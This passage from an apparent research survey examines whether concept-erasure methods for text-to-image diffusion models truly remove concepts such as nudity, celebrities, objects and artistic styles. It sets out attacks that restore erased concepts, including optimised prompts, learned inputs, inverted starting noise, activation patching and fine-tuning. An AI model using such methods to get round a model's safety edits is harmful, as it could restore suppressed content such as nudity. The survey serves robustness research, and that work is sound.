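The revised method penalises noisy pictures that become much too short at any stage between the finished picture and the starting noise. With this penalty, the random network's pictures of Taylor Swift got much worse, and a celebrity detector no longer recognised her in the three examples shown. The erased models, however, still reproduced their concepts. After ESD, the method succeeded for 90% of churches and 60% of Van Gogh pictures, compared with 66% and 32% for the best prompt-based attack.

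This is better evidence than the earlier result, but the penalty again measures only length. A random network is also much easier to rule out than a reference model trained on everything except the concept.

For churches, the new attack also had similar success rates across eight erasure methods, from 78% to 94%, while the best prompt attack's rates ranged from 4% to 98%. Perhaps all eight methods left churches almost intact and differed only in how well they blocked prompts. Or the new attack's success may mainly reflect how well a model can reproduce photographs in general, which none of the methods set out to change. We can't separate these explanations without a model that was never trained on images of churches.

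### Models trained to resist attacks

Some newer methods search for inputs that bring the concept back and then train the model against them. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared one such method, Receler, with ESD and UCE on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The unedited model drew the named object in 96.1% of images. The table shows how often the object appeared after erasure.

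| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt designed to defeat erasure | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned input from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned input from the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise from the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise from the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

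The last two rows use an empty prompt. Receler, whose training had targeted text, fully resisted the hostile prompts and partly resisted the learned inputs, but its resistance didn't extend to starting noise from the erased model.

The learned inputs also show that ESD and UCE did more than disable the concept's name. Inputs that Weng and colleagues learned on the original model worked less than half as well on these erased models as inputs learned on the erased models themselves. Erasure had blocked many of the inputs that worked before, and optimisation found others. Weng and colleagues optimised a separate input for each picture, so an input only had to describe one aeroplane rather than aeroplanes in general. This makes their inputs less convincing evidence of a surviving concept than those of Pham and colleagues.

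UCE's results with starting noise are unsurprising. UCE edits how the network processes words and is designed to preserve everything else, so with an empty prompt the edited model should behave almost like the original. Starting noise that produces an aeroplane in the original model should therefore also produce one in the edited model.

In general, the inputs that can hold the most information are the most successful at bringing a concept back, but their success is the weakest evidence that the model still has it, because the input may supply the concept. Weng and colleagues write that inverted noise "inherently preserves concept-related information". Their proposed defence supports this. Early in sampling, it finds the part of the noisy picture linked to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. With starting noise from the erased model, this lowered the recovery rate from 92.9% to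 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Much of the earlier recovery had therefore depended on information in the noise.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two sources in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They kept the concept's name in the prompt and optimised the starting noise so that the erased model's predictions would match the original's. For six concepts erased with ESD, this succeeded 95.4% of the time when the search started from noise derived from a picture of the concept, and 60.8% when it started from random noise. The picture therefore accounted for more than a third of the successes in the first case.

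The remaining 60.8% also overstates what the optimisation recovered. Li and colleagues generated several images per prompt and counted a success if any of them showed the concept. Given ESD's ordinary failure rates in their study, five random starts per prompt could succeed up to about 45% of the time without any optimisation.

The best prompt attack succeeded about a quarter of the time against both AdvUnlearn and STEREO, two methods trained to resist attacks. Optimised starting noise succeeded 58% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 60% against STEREO.

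Pictures can also bring an erased concept back. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) describes an attack that adds an optimised picture to the text prompt. Its average success rate ranged from 73.4% to 97.4% across four kinds of erasure task. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same attack succeeded 62% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 50% against STEREO. Against their own erasure method, it succeeded 45% of the time and optimised noise succeeded 44%. Training can therefore make these inputs less effective, but it has not stopped them.

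### Putting features back inside the network

One can also change the network's activations during generation, without changing the prompt or starting noise. Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. They looked for features that responded less to a concept after erasure. As the erased model generated an image, they added the original model's response for a few dozen of these features to its activations.

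This often brought objects back. Bicycles reappeared in every image for four of the five methods tested on them, and cats in 62% to 81% of images for five of six. Adding the same values to randomly chosen features almost never worked. Most styles did not return. Monet's stayed at 0% for all six methods, and Van Gogh's reached at most 15%. Georges Seurat's style, built from small dots of paint, was an exception, with rates of 55% to 94%. For each concept and method, Shi and colleagues reported the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene, so the rates are somewhat inflated. Some images counted as successes showed only the concept's texture or parts.

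The failure to recover most styles doesn't show that erasure removed them. Pham and colleagues had recovered styles using learned inputs, and a few dozen features may be too few to represent a style. The successes are ambiguous too, because the added values came from the original model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may have built the object from the information they supplied.

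Every erased model went through the same procedure, so the differences between methods are more informative. When ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers, the intervention brought back cats in 74% of images and fire hydrants in 69%. When it had changed the other layers instead, the rates fell to 10% and 18%, although bicycles still came back every time. Those other layers help draw the object, so changing them may sometimes damage the model's ability to draw it as well as its response to the word.

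## Do some training objectives remove more than others?

ESD's loss applies only to predictions for the concept's name, which leaves many other ways to generate the concept. An objective that uses images of the concept might remove more of them. Lu and colleagues tested two such objectives, gradient ascent and task vectors, alongside ESD, UCE and STEREO, which trains against learned inputs.

### Making the model worse at the concept

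Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It changes the weights so that the squared error on noisy pictures of, say, churches rises instead of falling:

‖ε − ε(z, c)‖²

Lu and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each concept with the original model, then trained on the pictures and their prompts for 60 steps, or 10 for two of the concepts.

Because the training pictures are finished churches with noise added, the model keeps meeting half-formed churches throughout, unlike ESD's learning copy.

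Gradient ascent has no target, however. ESD's loss reaches zero when the network's prediction matches its target. Gradient ascent instead raises the error, which on average equals a constant plus the squared distance between the network's prediction and the ideal one. It can increase this distance without limit and in any direction. The gradient also grows with the distance, so the damage tends to speed up. Lu and colleagues kept the training short and the learning rate low to protect the rest of the model.

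Task vectors limit the size of the change. Engineers first train a copy of the model to draw more of the concept. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the copy's weights, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and the edited model has the weights

θ₀ − ατ

where α sets the strength. If the copy trained for a single small step, subtracting τ would be exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the methods differ, because the task vector comes from a model that is getting better at the concept, and its length is fixed before anyone subtracts it. Lu and colleagues trained each copy for 200 steps and used α = 1.75.

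*Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* trains the copy with empty captions, so the edit doesn't depend on any word. The paper tests this on a small digit generator whose prompt is eight numbers, few enough to search a grid of prompts exhaustively. One model learned to draw other digits when given the prompt for zero. With five values per number, or 390,625 prompts, the search found a prompt that still made this model draw zeros with very high probability. Subtracting a task vector instead gave a lower worst-case probability on every grid. On Stable Diffusion, resisting learned inputs took a larger α, which also damaged unrelated concepts more.

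### Training against the attack

STEREO takes a different approach. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, first alternate between erasing the concept and optimising an input that brings it back. Each input they find becomes something to erase in the next round. They then discard the resulting model, return to the original weights and train once more, towards this target:

ε(z) + [ε(z, a) − ε(z)] − average of [ε(z, vᵢ) − ε(z)]

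Each vᵢ is a learned input from the first stage, and a is an anchor prompt that describes a setting to keep, such as "parachute in the sky". The formula leaves out a rescaling of each direction. Subtracting the parachute from "parachute in the sky" leaves mostly sky, so the model learns to draw the sky when someone asks for a parachute.

This target is still a negatively guided prediction, so STEREO imitates a steered sampler just as ESD does. Unlike ESD, it trains on learned inputs as well as the concept's name and uses an anchor to specify what to preserve.

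### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model learns to steer away from the concept but may still be able to generate it. In destruction-based removal, training lowers the probability the model gives to images of the concept, so the concept should not appear whatever the input. They place ESD and UCE in the first group, and gradient ascent closest to the second.

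They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 concepts, one at a time. Ten were objects: springer spaniels, airliners, garbage trucks, parachutes, cassette players, chainsaws, tench, French horns, golf balls and churches. The other three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. RECE, in the table, is related to UCE. It repeatedly finds inputs that revive the concept and edits them out with an exact formula.

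The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the "half-made" columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model finished the picture. The last column gives the recognition rate for the 12 concepts that were not erased.

| Method | Name | Learned input | Half-made, 5 steps | Half-made, 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
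| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

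All seven methods suppressed the concept about equally well when the prompt named it, but they differed sharply in how well they resisted learned inputs. Learned inputs brought the concept back in 71.2% of images from UCE but only 0.6% from gradient ascent. Searching for text prompts worked somewhat better against gradient ascent, succeeding 6.5% of the time.

The choice of layers to train matters as well as the objective. ESD-x and ESD-u share a loss and differ only in which layers they train, yet learned inputs brought the erased concept back twice as often with ESD-x. When Shi and colleagues restored features, nudity returned in 71% of images after ESD-x and 48% after ESD-u.

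STEREO fits the distinction poorly. It resembles the destructive methods when the attacker uses a learned input, but with ten steps of help from the original model, the concept reappeared in 21.2% of images, several times the rate for gradient ascent or task vectors. Its loss is also the same kind as ESD's. Lu and colleagues accept that the division is not absolute, and a scale from weaker to stronger erasure would describe most of the table as well as two categories do. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) offers some support for separate categories, since it reports distinct regimes of removal in how erasure methods change a model's scores.

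Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated in place of the concept. A model that has lost a concept but still follows the prompt should consistently generate something close to it, while a model that avoids the concept should generate more varied images. As they strengthened each edit, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on one replacement, and ESD gave more varied results. But a method that maps "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" would also produce a consistent, closely related replacement without removing the concept, and the researchers acknowledge that avoidance can look like this.

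### Two weaker tests

The extra-noise test adds more random noise than usual after each sampling step, in case the concept lies just off the model's normal path. Lu and colleagues made 24 versions of each image with different noise settings and kept the one that best matched the concept's name. Choosing the best of 24 could explain much of the result. ESD-u draws the erased concept in 1% of ordinary images, so 24 independent tries would produce it at least once about 21% of the time, not far below the 27.7% they observed. They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a positive probability, but the proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model.

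In the inpainting test, the erased model filled in a square cut from the middle of a picture of the concept. A classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the original model. This is weak evidence about erasure, because the square covered only a fifth of the picture and the classifier could also use the rest.

A separate score measured how well the filled-in square alone matched the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. By this measure, ESD-u restored less of the concept than the two methods that supposedly destroy it. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, but they don't support the proposed grouping. The task-vector model could also still complete a recognisable *Starry Night*.

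### Does a half-made image already contain the concept?

The partly denoised pictures are open to the same objection as optimised starting noise, because the input may supply the concept. After five steps, a picture still looks like static. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, α, the weight on the clean picture x in the mixture z = αx + σε, is then only about 0.13, and it is about 0.2 after ten steps. But even a faint signal, spread over thousands of numbers, is enough to set a rough layout. A model never trained on churches might follow the outline of a nave and a steeple and draw something that a classifier labels as a church.

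How much the test can show therefore depends on how many steps the original model runs. If it runs none, this is the ordinary test of the prompt, and if it runs all 50, the picture is already finished and every erased model would "return" the concept. UCE's rate rises from 4.4% with no steps to 42.7% after five and 62.1% after ten, as we would expect if the early steps put part of the concept in the picture.

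Comparing the methods is more informative, because they all received half-made pictures from the same original model. After ten steps, the gradient ascent model completed the concept in 3.2% of images and the STEREO model in 21.2%, so the layout alone doesn't guarantee success. The STEREO model may do better because it retains some knowledge of the concept, or because gradient ascent trained the other model to handle exactly such pictures badly. A model that had never seen the concept might score above or below 21.2%, and without that figure we can't tell whether STEREO's rate is evidence that the concept survived.

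*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) uses this test both as its main evaluation and as a signal in its erasure procedure. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of removal, because training on a test can improve the score without having the same effect on other routes to the concept. The same caution applies to STEREO's resistance to learned inputs. Srivatsan and colleagues used different example pictures for training and testing, but the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues found that attacks using optimised starting noise, which STEREO does not train against, still worked more than half the time.

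### Can damage pass for removal?

The three models that best resisted learned inputs were also the worst at generating concepts they weren't trained to erase. The original model's images of these concepts were recognisable about 78% of the time, and the gradient ascent and STEREO models lost about a third of that accuracy. Learned inputs may have failed only because these models generate poor images.

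Most of the loss must be specific to the erased concept. If gradient ascent had damaged every concept equally, learned inputs should still have produced the erased one far more often than 0.6% of the time, since the model drew the other concepts correctly in 52.2% of images. A direct check would be to optimise an input for parachutes on the model with churches erased. If that worked about half the time, it would show that the attack still works on a damaged model. Lu and colleagues don't report such a check.

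Srivatsan and colleagues provide better evidence that damage to a model and resistance to attack don't always go together. They erased nudity with several versions of their method and attacked each one with learned inputs. A lower FID indicates better image quality.

| Model | Nudity with learned input | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 14.1 |
| STEREO after the first stage | 54.7% | 50.3 |
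| ESD's loss, trained on the learned inputs | 35.8% | 38.1 |
| Ablating Concepts' loss, trained on the learned inputs | 86.3% | 19.9 |
| Complete STEREO | 4.2% | 15.1 |

The most damaged model still produced nudity more than half the time. Severely damaging a generator is therefore not enough to remove a concept, even when the damage comes from repeated attempts to erase that concept. The complete method was far more resistant, and its FID was close to the original model's.

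Other researchers measured much more damage from STEREO. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) compared images from each nudity-erased model with the original model's images for the same 5,000 captions. Their difference score was 139.5 for STEREO, 13.9 for ESD and 4.1 for UCE. *SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO withstands learned inputs but lowers image quality. Both papers propose competing methods, but their results agree with the low accuracy that Lu and colleagues found. A good FID may also hide some of the damage, because FID doesn't measure whether a model still draws what it used to for a given caption.

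DUO, another method in the comparison by Chatthee and colleagues, is a clearer case of resistance without heavy damage. It uses preference training, which here makes the model denoise pictures of the concept less accurately. Attacks using learned inputs succeeded 1% of the time against DUO, compared with 69% for ESD, and DUO's images differed less from the original model's (6.4, compared with 13.9 for ESD). But a search for text prompts succeeded against DUO 47% of the time, so the 1% rate doesn't measure how much of the concept remained.

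Learned inputs might also be expected to fail against gradient ascent in particular, because the attack looks for an input that lowers the model's error on noisy pictures of the concept, while gradient ascent trains the weights to raise that same error. Raising the error may amount to real removal, since a model that had never seen churches would also denoise them less well. But such a model would still have learned to denoise walls, towers and windows, and nothing in gradient ascent stops the error from rising above that model's.

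Making a network handle churches much worse than unfamiliar buildings would be a kind of avoidance, because the network would have to distinguish churches from other buildings. Similarly, someone who answers every true-or-false question wrongly must know the answers, since guessing would get about half of them right. The network would pass any test that only counts churches in its output, but its weights would still hold information about them.

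### What happens to neighbouring concepts

Some damage to related concepts may be unavoidable even with perfect removal. A model learns about bell towers and stained glass from photographs of churches, so a model trained without those photographs would probably draw both less well. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and vice versa. Without a reference model that was never trained on the erased concept, it is hard to say how much of the damage is excessive.

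Erasing a concept mainly damages closely related concepts. Bui and colleagues report that erasing one concept can damage a second much more than erasing the second damages the first. Whatever they erased, even Taylor Swift or nudity, the model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes, which are small structures that hold church bells. The original model drew both correctly only about 60% of the time, while it drew most of the other concepts almost perfectly.

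A weakly learned concept can thus fade without any training aimed at it. If someone had tried to erase oboes, part of the apparent success would have come from how weakly the model had learned them. One objective could therefore seem to remove more than another only because it was tested on concepts that were easier to disrupt.

More damage doesn't reliably mean more suppression, either. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods with 5,056 prompts, which combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects in images from three of the edited models.

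| Model | Erased objects | Objects to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile prompts, suppressed more than ESD and did about as much damage. UCE suppressed slightly more than ESD and did much less damage. Deeper erasure therefore did not consistently do more damage on these prompts, although it generally did among the methods in Lu and colleagues' study.

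An edit that harms neighbouring concepts can also miss part of the concept it targets. Erasing "car" could leave red cars intact, and erasing "red car" could turn a red bus white. When Saha and colleagues erased broad categories such as "vehicle", more specific members still appeared more than 80% of the time in six categories. They also erased "couch" and then asked for a blue couch and a potted plant. The model drew two blue potted plants, so the couch was gone but its colour had moved to the plant, which was supposed to stay unchanged.

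## Does further training bring the concept back, and what does that prove?

People who download an image generator often train it further, for example on a few photographs of their dog. Unlike a learned input or a chosen starting noise, this changes the weights, and an erased concept may return as a result. What a return proves depends on what the new training supplied. Researchers have run three different experiments:

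- Training on unrelated pictures. If an erased celebrity's face returns after a model has trained only on pictures of other people, the face can't have come from those pictures, so the weights must have kept it.
- Training on pictures of the concept. Even a model that never saw a church can learn to draw one from enough examples. A return is therefore informative only if the erased model learns faster than a never-trained reference.
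- Training towards the original model's outputs. Here the original model supplies the concept. Even a network with random weights can learn from another model this way, so a return says little about what the erased model had kept.

### Unrelated pictures

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) and several types of unsafe content, each as a separate task. They then trained each model further on pictures of the same general type that did not show the erased concepts. For the celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other famous people, including Elizabeth Taylor and George Takei.

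The further training usually ran for 1,000 steps with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. For UCE, the researchers trained all the weights. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased celebrities and objects before and after this training. MACE erases concepts by combining a direct edit, similar to UCE's, with some training. The other methods all erase concepts by retraining weights.

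| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Some of these erasures, such as SalUn's erasure of objects, had barely worked in the first place. But EraseDiff had suppressed the celebrities completely, and after further training they returned in more than two thirds of the images. Iron Man returned less often, in at most 36.7% of images, and that test used few prompts.

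Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE and found that recovery grew with both the number of pictures and the number of training steps. With 50 pictures, the celebrities reappeared in 16% of images after 1,000 steps, while with 250 pictures they reappeared in 12% after 20 steps. For ESD, recovery also rose sharply with the number of concepts erased together, but the other six methods showed no such effect.

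Erased objects occasionally appeared in pictures of something else, but for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method. For example, one model drew a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane.

Pictures of other celebrities may not be entirely unrelated to Andrew Garfield, since training on them can help a model recover its ability to draw portraits. But they don't show what he looks like, so his return is strong evidence that the weights still held his face. Suriyakumar and colleagues used generated pictures, however, and any that came from the original Stable Diffusion would also train the erased model to imitate the original in general. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure did more than a shared topic to bring back erased text, so topic may be the wrong measure of relatedness.

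Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, ran a cleaner test on CIFAR-10. They erased one class at a time, then trained the model on the other nine, using real photographs that the original model had not trained on. After the erasure, none of 1,000 generated images showed the erased class. During the further training, the share of images showing it reached 78% on average for a form of gradient ascent and 33% for SalUn. A model can't learn what the label "deer" means from pictures of cats and trucks, so most of the recovered ability must have come from the weights.

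Longer erasure made recovery harder. When Yuan and colleagues halved the number of erasure steps, the averages rose to 95% and 52%. With their own method, which trains the erased label on pictures of another class, recovery was 30% after 10,000 erasure steps and 8% after 20,000.

Researchers erased Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion, then trained the model on other styles. When they had used 1,000 steps of ESD for the erasure, this training brought the style back in every image. But the original model had generated the training images, so the style returned partly because the erased model was learning to imitate the original.

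Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoided that problem by training on pictures from a different model, Stable Diffusion 3. They trained in ten stages, starting with subjects close to the erased one and moving to more distant ones. Golf balls returned in up to 75% of images when ESD-u had been used to erase them, and up to 55% with ESD-x. Van Gogh's style returned in up to 71% with ESD-u but only 19% with ESD-x.

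The ranking had been the opposite with learned inputs, which brought concepts back twice as often after ESD-x as after ESD-u. A method's resistance to learned inputs is therefore separate from its resistance to further training, and neither measures how much of a concept remains.

If a concept returns after unrelated training, that is good evidence that it survived, but failure to return is not good evidence that it's gone. The UCE results show this most clearly. Unrelated training hardly brought back the celebrities or objects, even though learned inputs and starting noise had easily recovered concepts erased with UCE.

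### Ordinary customisation and a defence

*Erased but Recoverable* examines which parts of a model an erasure should change to survive such training. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The researchers fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers, and ranked the heads by how little the direction and size of their outputs changed.

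The researchers then erased concepts with several methods and fine-tuned the erased models. The 30 most stable heads ended up closer to their original outputs than randomly chosen heads or the 30 least stable ones. They conclude that an erasure stored in stable heads is easily lost, because later training tends to restore those heads. But ending up closer to its original output doesn't prove that a head moved back, since the erasure may have moved it less to begin with.

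Their defence, Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure (SHACE), freezes these 30 heads, so erasure has to change other weights instead. Its loss uses a negatively guided target like ESD's, with pictures of the concept and a mixture of prompts.

To test whether further training brings the concept back, researchers customised each erased model on four photographs of one dog, using 200 steps of DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. Each cell in the table gives the share of prompts that produced the erased concept before and after this customisation. Co-Erasing trains on pictures as well as words, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during erasure.

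| Method | Gun, plain prompts | Gun, hostile prompts | Nudity, plain prompts | Van Gogh, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

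Photographs of a dog contain nothing about guns, so the increases again suggest that the models retained the erased concepts. The increases are mostly smaller than in *Unstable Unlearning*, perhaps because the training was shorter and its subject was less related to those concepts. UCE was also less stable here than the celebrity results suggest, since nudity nearly doubled.

SHACE held up well, and after 600 steps of customisation guns still appeared for only 8% of plain prompts. A further comparison casts doubt on the explanation, however. The researchers repeated the gun experiment with different choices of frozen heads:

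| Frozen heads | Plain prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Freezing any 30 heads prevented most of the concept's return on plain prompts. On hostile prompts, the concept appeared much less often with the stable heads, but most of that advantage existed before customisation. The rates then rose by similar amounts, at 8, 10 and 6 percentage points. Freezing some heads clearly helps an erasure last, but there is little evidence that they need to be the stable ones.

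SHACE also leaves the frozen heads unchanged from the original model, so its erasure can't persist because it removed more from those heads. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that neither SHACE nor the other methods guarantee anything if someone trains on pictures of the erased concept itself.

### Pictures of the concept

In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) brought erased concepts back by further training on only a few pictures. Their method, MemoRa, finds the starting noise from which the erased model would reproduce each picture. It blends pairs of these noises to generate more training pictures, then trains a LoRA adapter on the enlarged set. After ESD had been used to erase nudity, three pairs were enough to raise its rate from 20% to 68% of the original model's.

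The table shows how much of the gap between the erased and original models this training closed. The last column gives each nudity-erased model's FID before the recovery training. The original model's FID is 17.0.

| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | FID after erasing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 81% | 72% | 18.1 |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 62% | 33.5 |
| EraseDiff | 7% | 52% | 51% | 233.2 |
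| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 18% | 19.2 |
| SHS | 0% | 0% | 2% | 129.3 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, where a concept returns quickly, from long-term forgetting, where it returns slowly or not at all. They suggest that in short-term forgetting the model loses only the link from the prompt to the concept, while in long-term forgetting something else replaces the concept. They measured the recovery rates, but their explanation of what happened inside the models is a hypothesis.

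AdvUnlearn is a problem for the hypothesis because it changes the text encoder, while MemoRa tries to reverse the effect by training the denoising network. Parachutes hardly came back, but the layers that generate them could be exactly as they were in the original model. Anyone could recover the parachutes without any training by putting the original text encoder back.

SHS and EraseDiff resisted relearning of nudity because the models had largely stopped producing normal pictures, as their FIDs show. In *Unstable Unlearning*, where the erased models still worked well, further training on unrelated pictures brought back nearly all the objects these two methods had erased. Slow relearning in one experiment therefore doesn't establish that a method removes concepts.

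The most convincing result in *Memory Self-Regeneration* comes from an experiment close to training on unrelated pictures. After erasing nudity with ESD, the researchers trained the model only on pictures of naked men and then asked for women. Across 100 images, a detector found 158 exposed female breasts, up from 39 before the training and the same number as for the original model. The pictures of men may have taught the model to leave out clothes, but they can't have supplied the female anatomy, which had to come from the weights.

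Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used DreamBooth to bring back the ten kinds of object from the earlier tests. After 500 steps, average recognition rose from 0.5% to 47.0% for ESD and from 11.2% to 58.3% for UCE, compared with 74.9% for the original model. They conclude that the concepts had stayed in the weights, but DreamBooth can also teach a model things it has never seen.

Some results show that the new pictures were supplying the concept. After UCE and DreamBooth, chainsaws were recognisable in 98.5% of images, compared with 77.3% for the original model. Retention alone can't explain why the model drew chainsaws more reliably than before the erasure. Recognisable golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15.0%, so the training could also damage a concept that the erasure had left largely in place.

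*UNO* (2025) compares models that had unlearned a class with a model retrained without it, using two small image datasets, the MNIST digits and the CelebA faces. After 50 further training steps on 20 examples, every unlearned model on CelebA regained more of the class than the retrained model did, which is good evidence that the unlearned models had kept something of it. On MNIST, every unlearned model regained less than the retrained one.

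The MNIST models pass this test of removal, since they were no better at relearning than the reference. But they differed from a model that had never seen the class, perhaps because the unlearning had trained them to avoid it. *UNO* has no such reference for ImageNet, where retraining would have taken too much compute. It reports that ESD was particularly resistant to relearning there, which seems to conflict with the DreamBooth results. Without a reference, we can't tell from either finding how much ESD removed.

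### The original model's outputs

Liu and Zhang also reversed ESD's training. They trained the erased model towards a prediction that adds the concept direction instead of subtracting it. For churches, the target was the prediction for "a photo of a building" plus a multiple of the direction for "church". Average recognition rose to 76.7% for ESD, slightly above the original model's rate, and to 48.8% for UCE.

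The concept direction used here almost certainly came from the original model, because after successful erasure with ESD or UCE, the erased model's own direction for "church" no longer points towards churches. If so, the experiment shows that the erased network can still learn to draw the objects, but not that it had kept them. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) also trains an erased model towards the original model's outputs.

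Many experiments mix this kind of training with pictures of the concept. Li and colleagues trained erased models on Van Gogh pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion, for 100 steps with one picture per step. Their own erasure method suppressed the style in 99% of images before training on these pictures and in none afterward. AdvUnlearn's rate fell from 92% to 72.5%. How well a method suppresses a concept at first is therefore a poor guide to how long the suppression lasts.

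The style's fast return shows that the edit is easy to reverse, but not how much of the style survived it. The model could have relearned the style from the training pictures, which showed it as the original model rendered it.

### Why a small edit might come undone

Erasure usually changes a trained model as little as possible, to preserve everything else it can generate. Yuan and colleagues argue that this leaves the weights close to the original ones but not in a new stable position, so ordinary training pulls them back.

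A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose the original weights minimise the loss on ordinary pictures, and erasure adds a small change δ. Near the minimum, the gradient of the loss is approximately Hδ, where H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. One training step with learning rate r then turns δ into

δ − rHδ

In a direction with curvature h, each training step with learning rate r multiplies the edit by 1 − rh. If rh is 0.01, 0.7% of the edit is left after 500 steps. If rh is 0.0001, 95% is left. Training on unrelated pictures therefore undoes the parts of an edit that make those pictures worse, and hardly affects the rest.

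This would explain the difference between ESD and UCE. ESD damages other concepts, so training on pictures of those concepts tends to reverse the edit. Training on such pictures should do little to reverse a UCE edit, because UCE is designed to preserve other concepts. The same explanation would also fit the CIFAR-10 results, where gradient ascent harmed the other classes most and was the easiest to reverse. But the calculation assumes that the edit is small and that the original model is at a minimum of its training loss, and it is still a conjecture that it describes real erased models.

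Aladawi and colleagues partly tested whether shared visual features cause the recovery. They continued ESD-u's training for another 100 steps, but blocked changes in directions that the network uses for visually similar concepts. For golf balls, these included pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls. Van Gogh's peak rate then fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% they counted as a return, and golf balls came back later than before. Blocking the directions for look-alikes worked better than blocking those for other sports balls, as we would expect if shared visual features cause the recovery. The extra erasure steps may also have reduced it.

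The same approach had no effect on golf balls after ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues say this is because ESD-x breaks only the link from the word to the picture, which later training can easily restore. But they also say Van Gogh stayed suppressed after ESD-x because this link is hard to restore. They gave both explanations after seeing the results, and the two can't both hold in general.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze only a linear model, which predicts the noise as Wz for a matrix W. They assume that erasure sets W to zero in the concept's directions. They prove that further training makes W nonzero there if the training gradients overlap with those directions, and they call this the return of the concept.

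In this model, however, the gradient in an erased direction has size 2σ whatever the new pictures contain, because the network has to predict noise in every direction. If the new pictures contain nothing in that direction, the trained network removes anything there as noise. The weights become nonzero without the concept returning, so the proof doesn't explain why Andrew Garfield's face came back.

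## Is the answer the same for language models?

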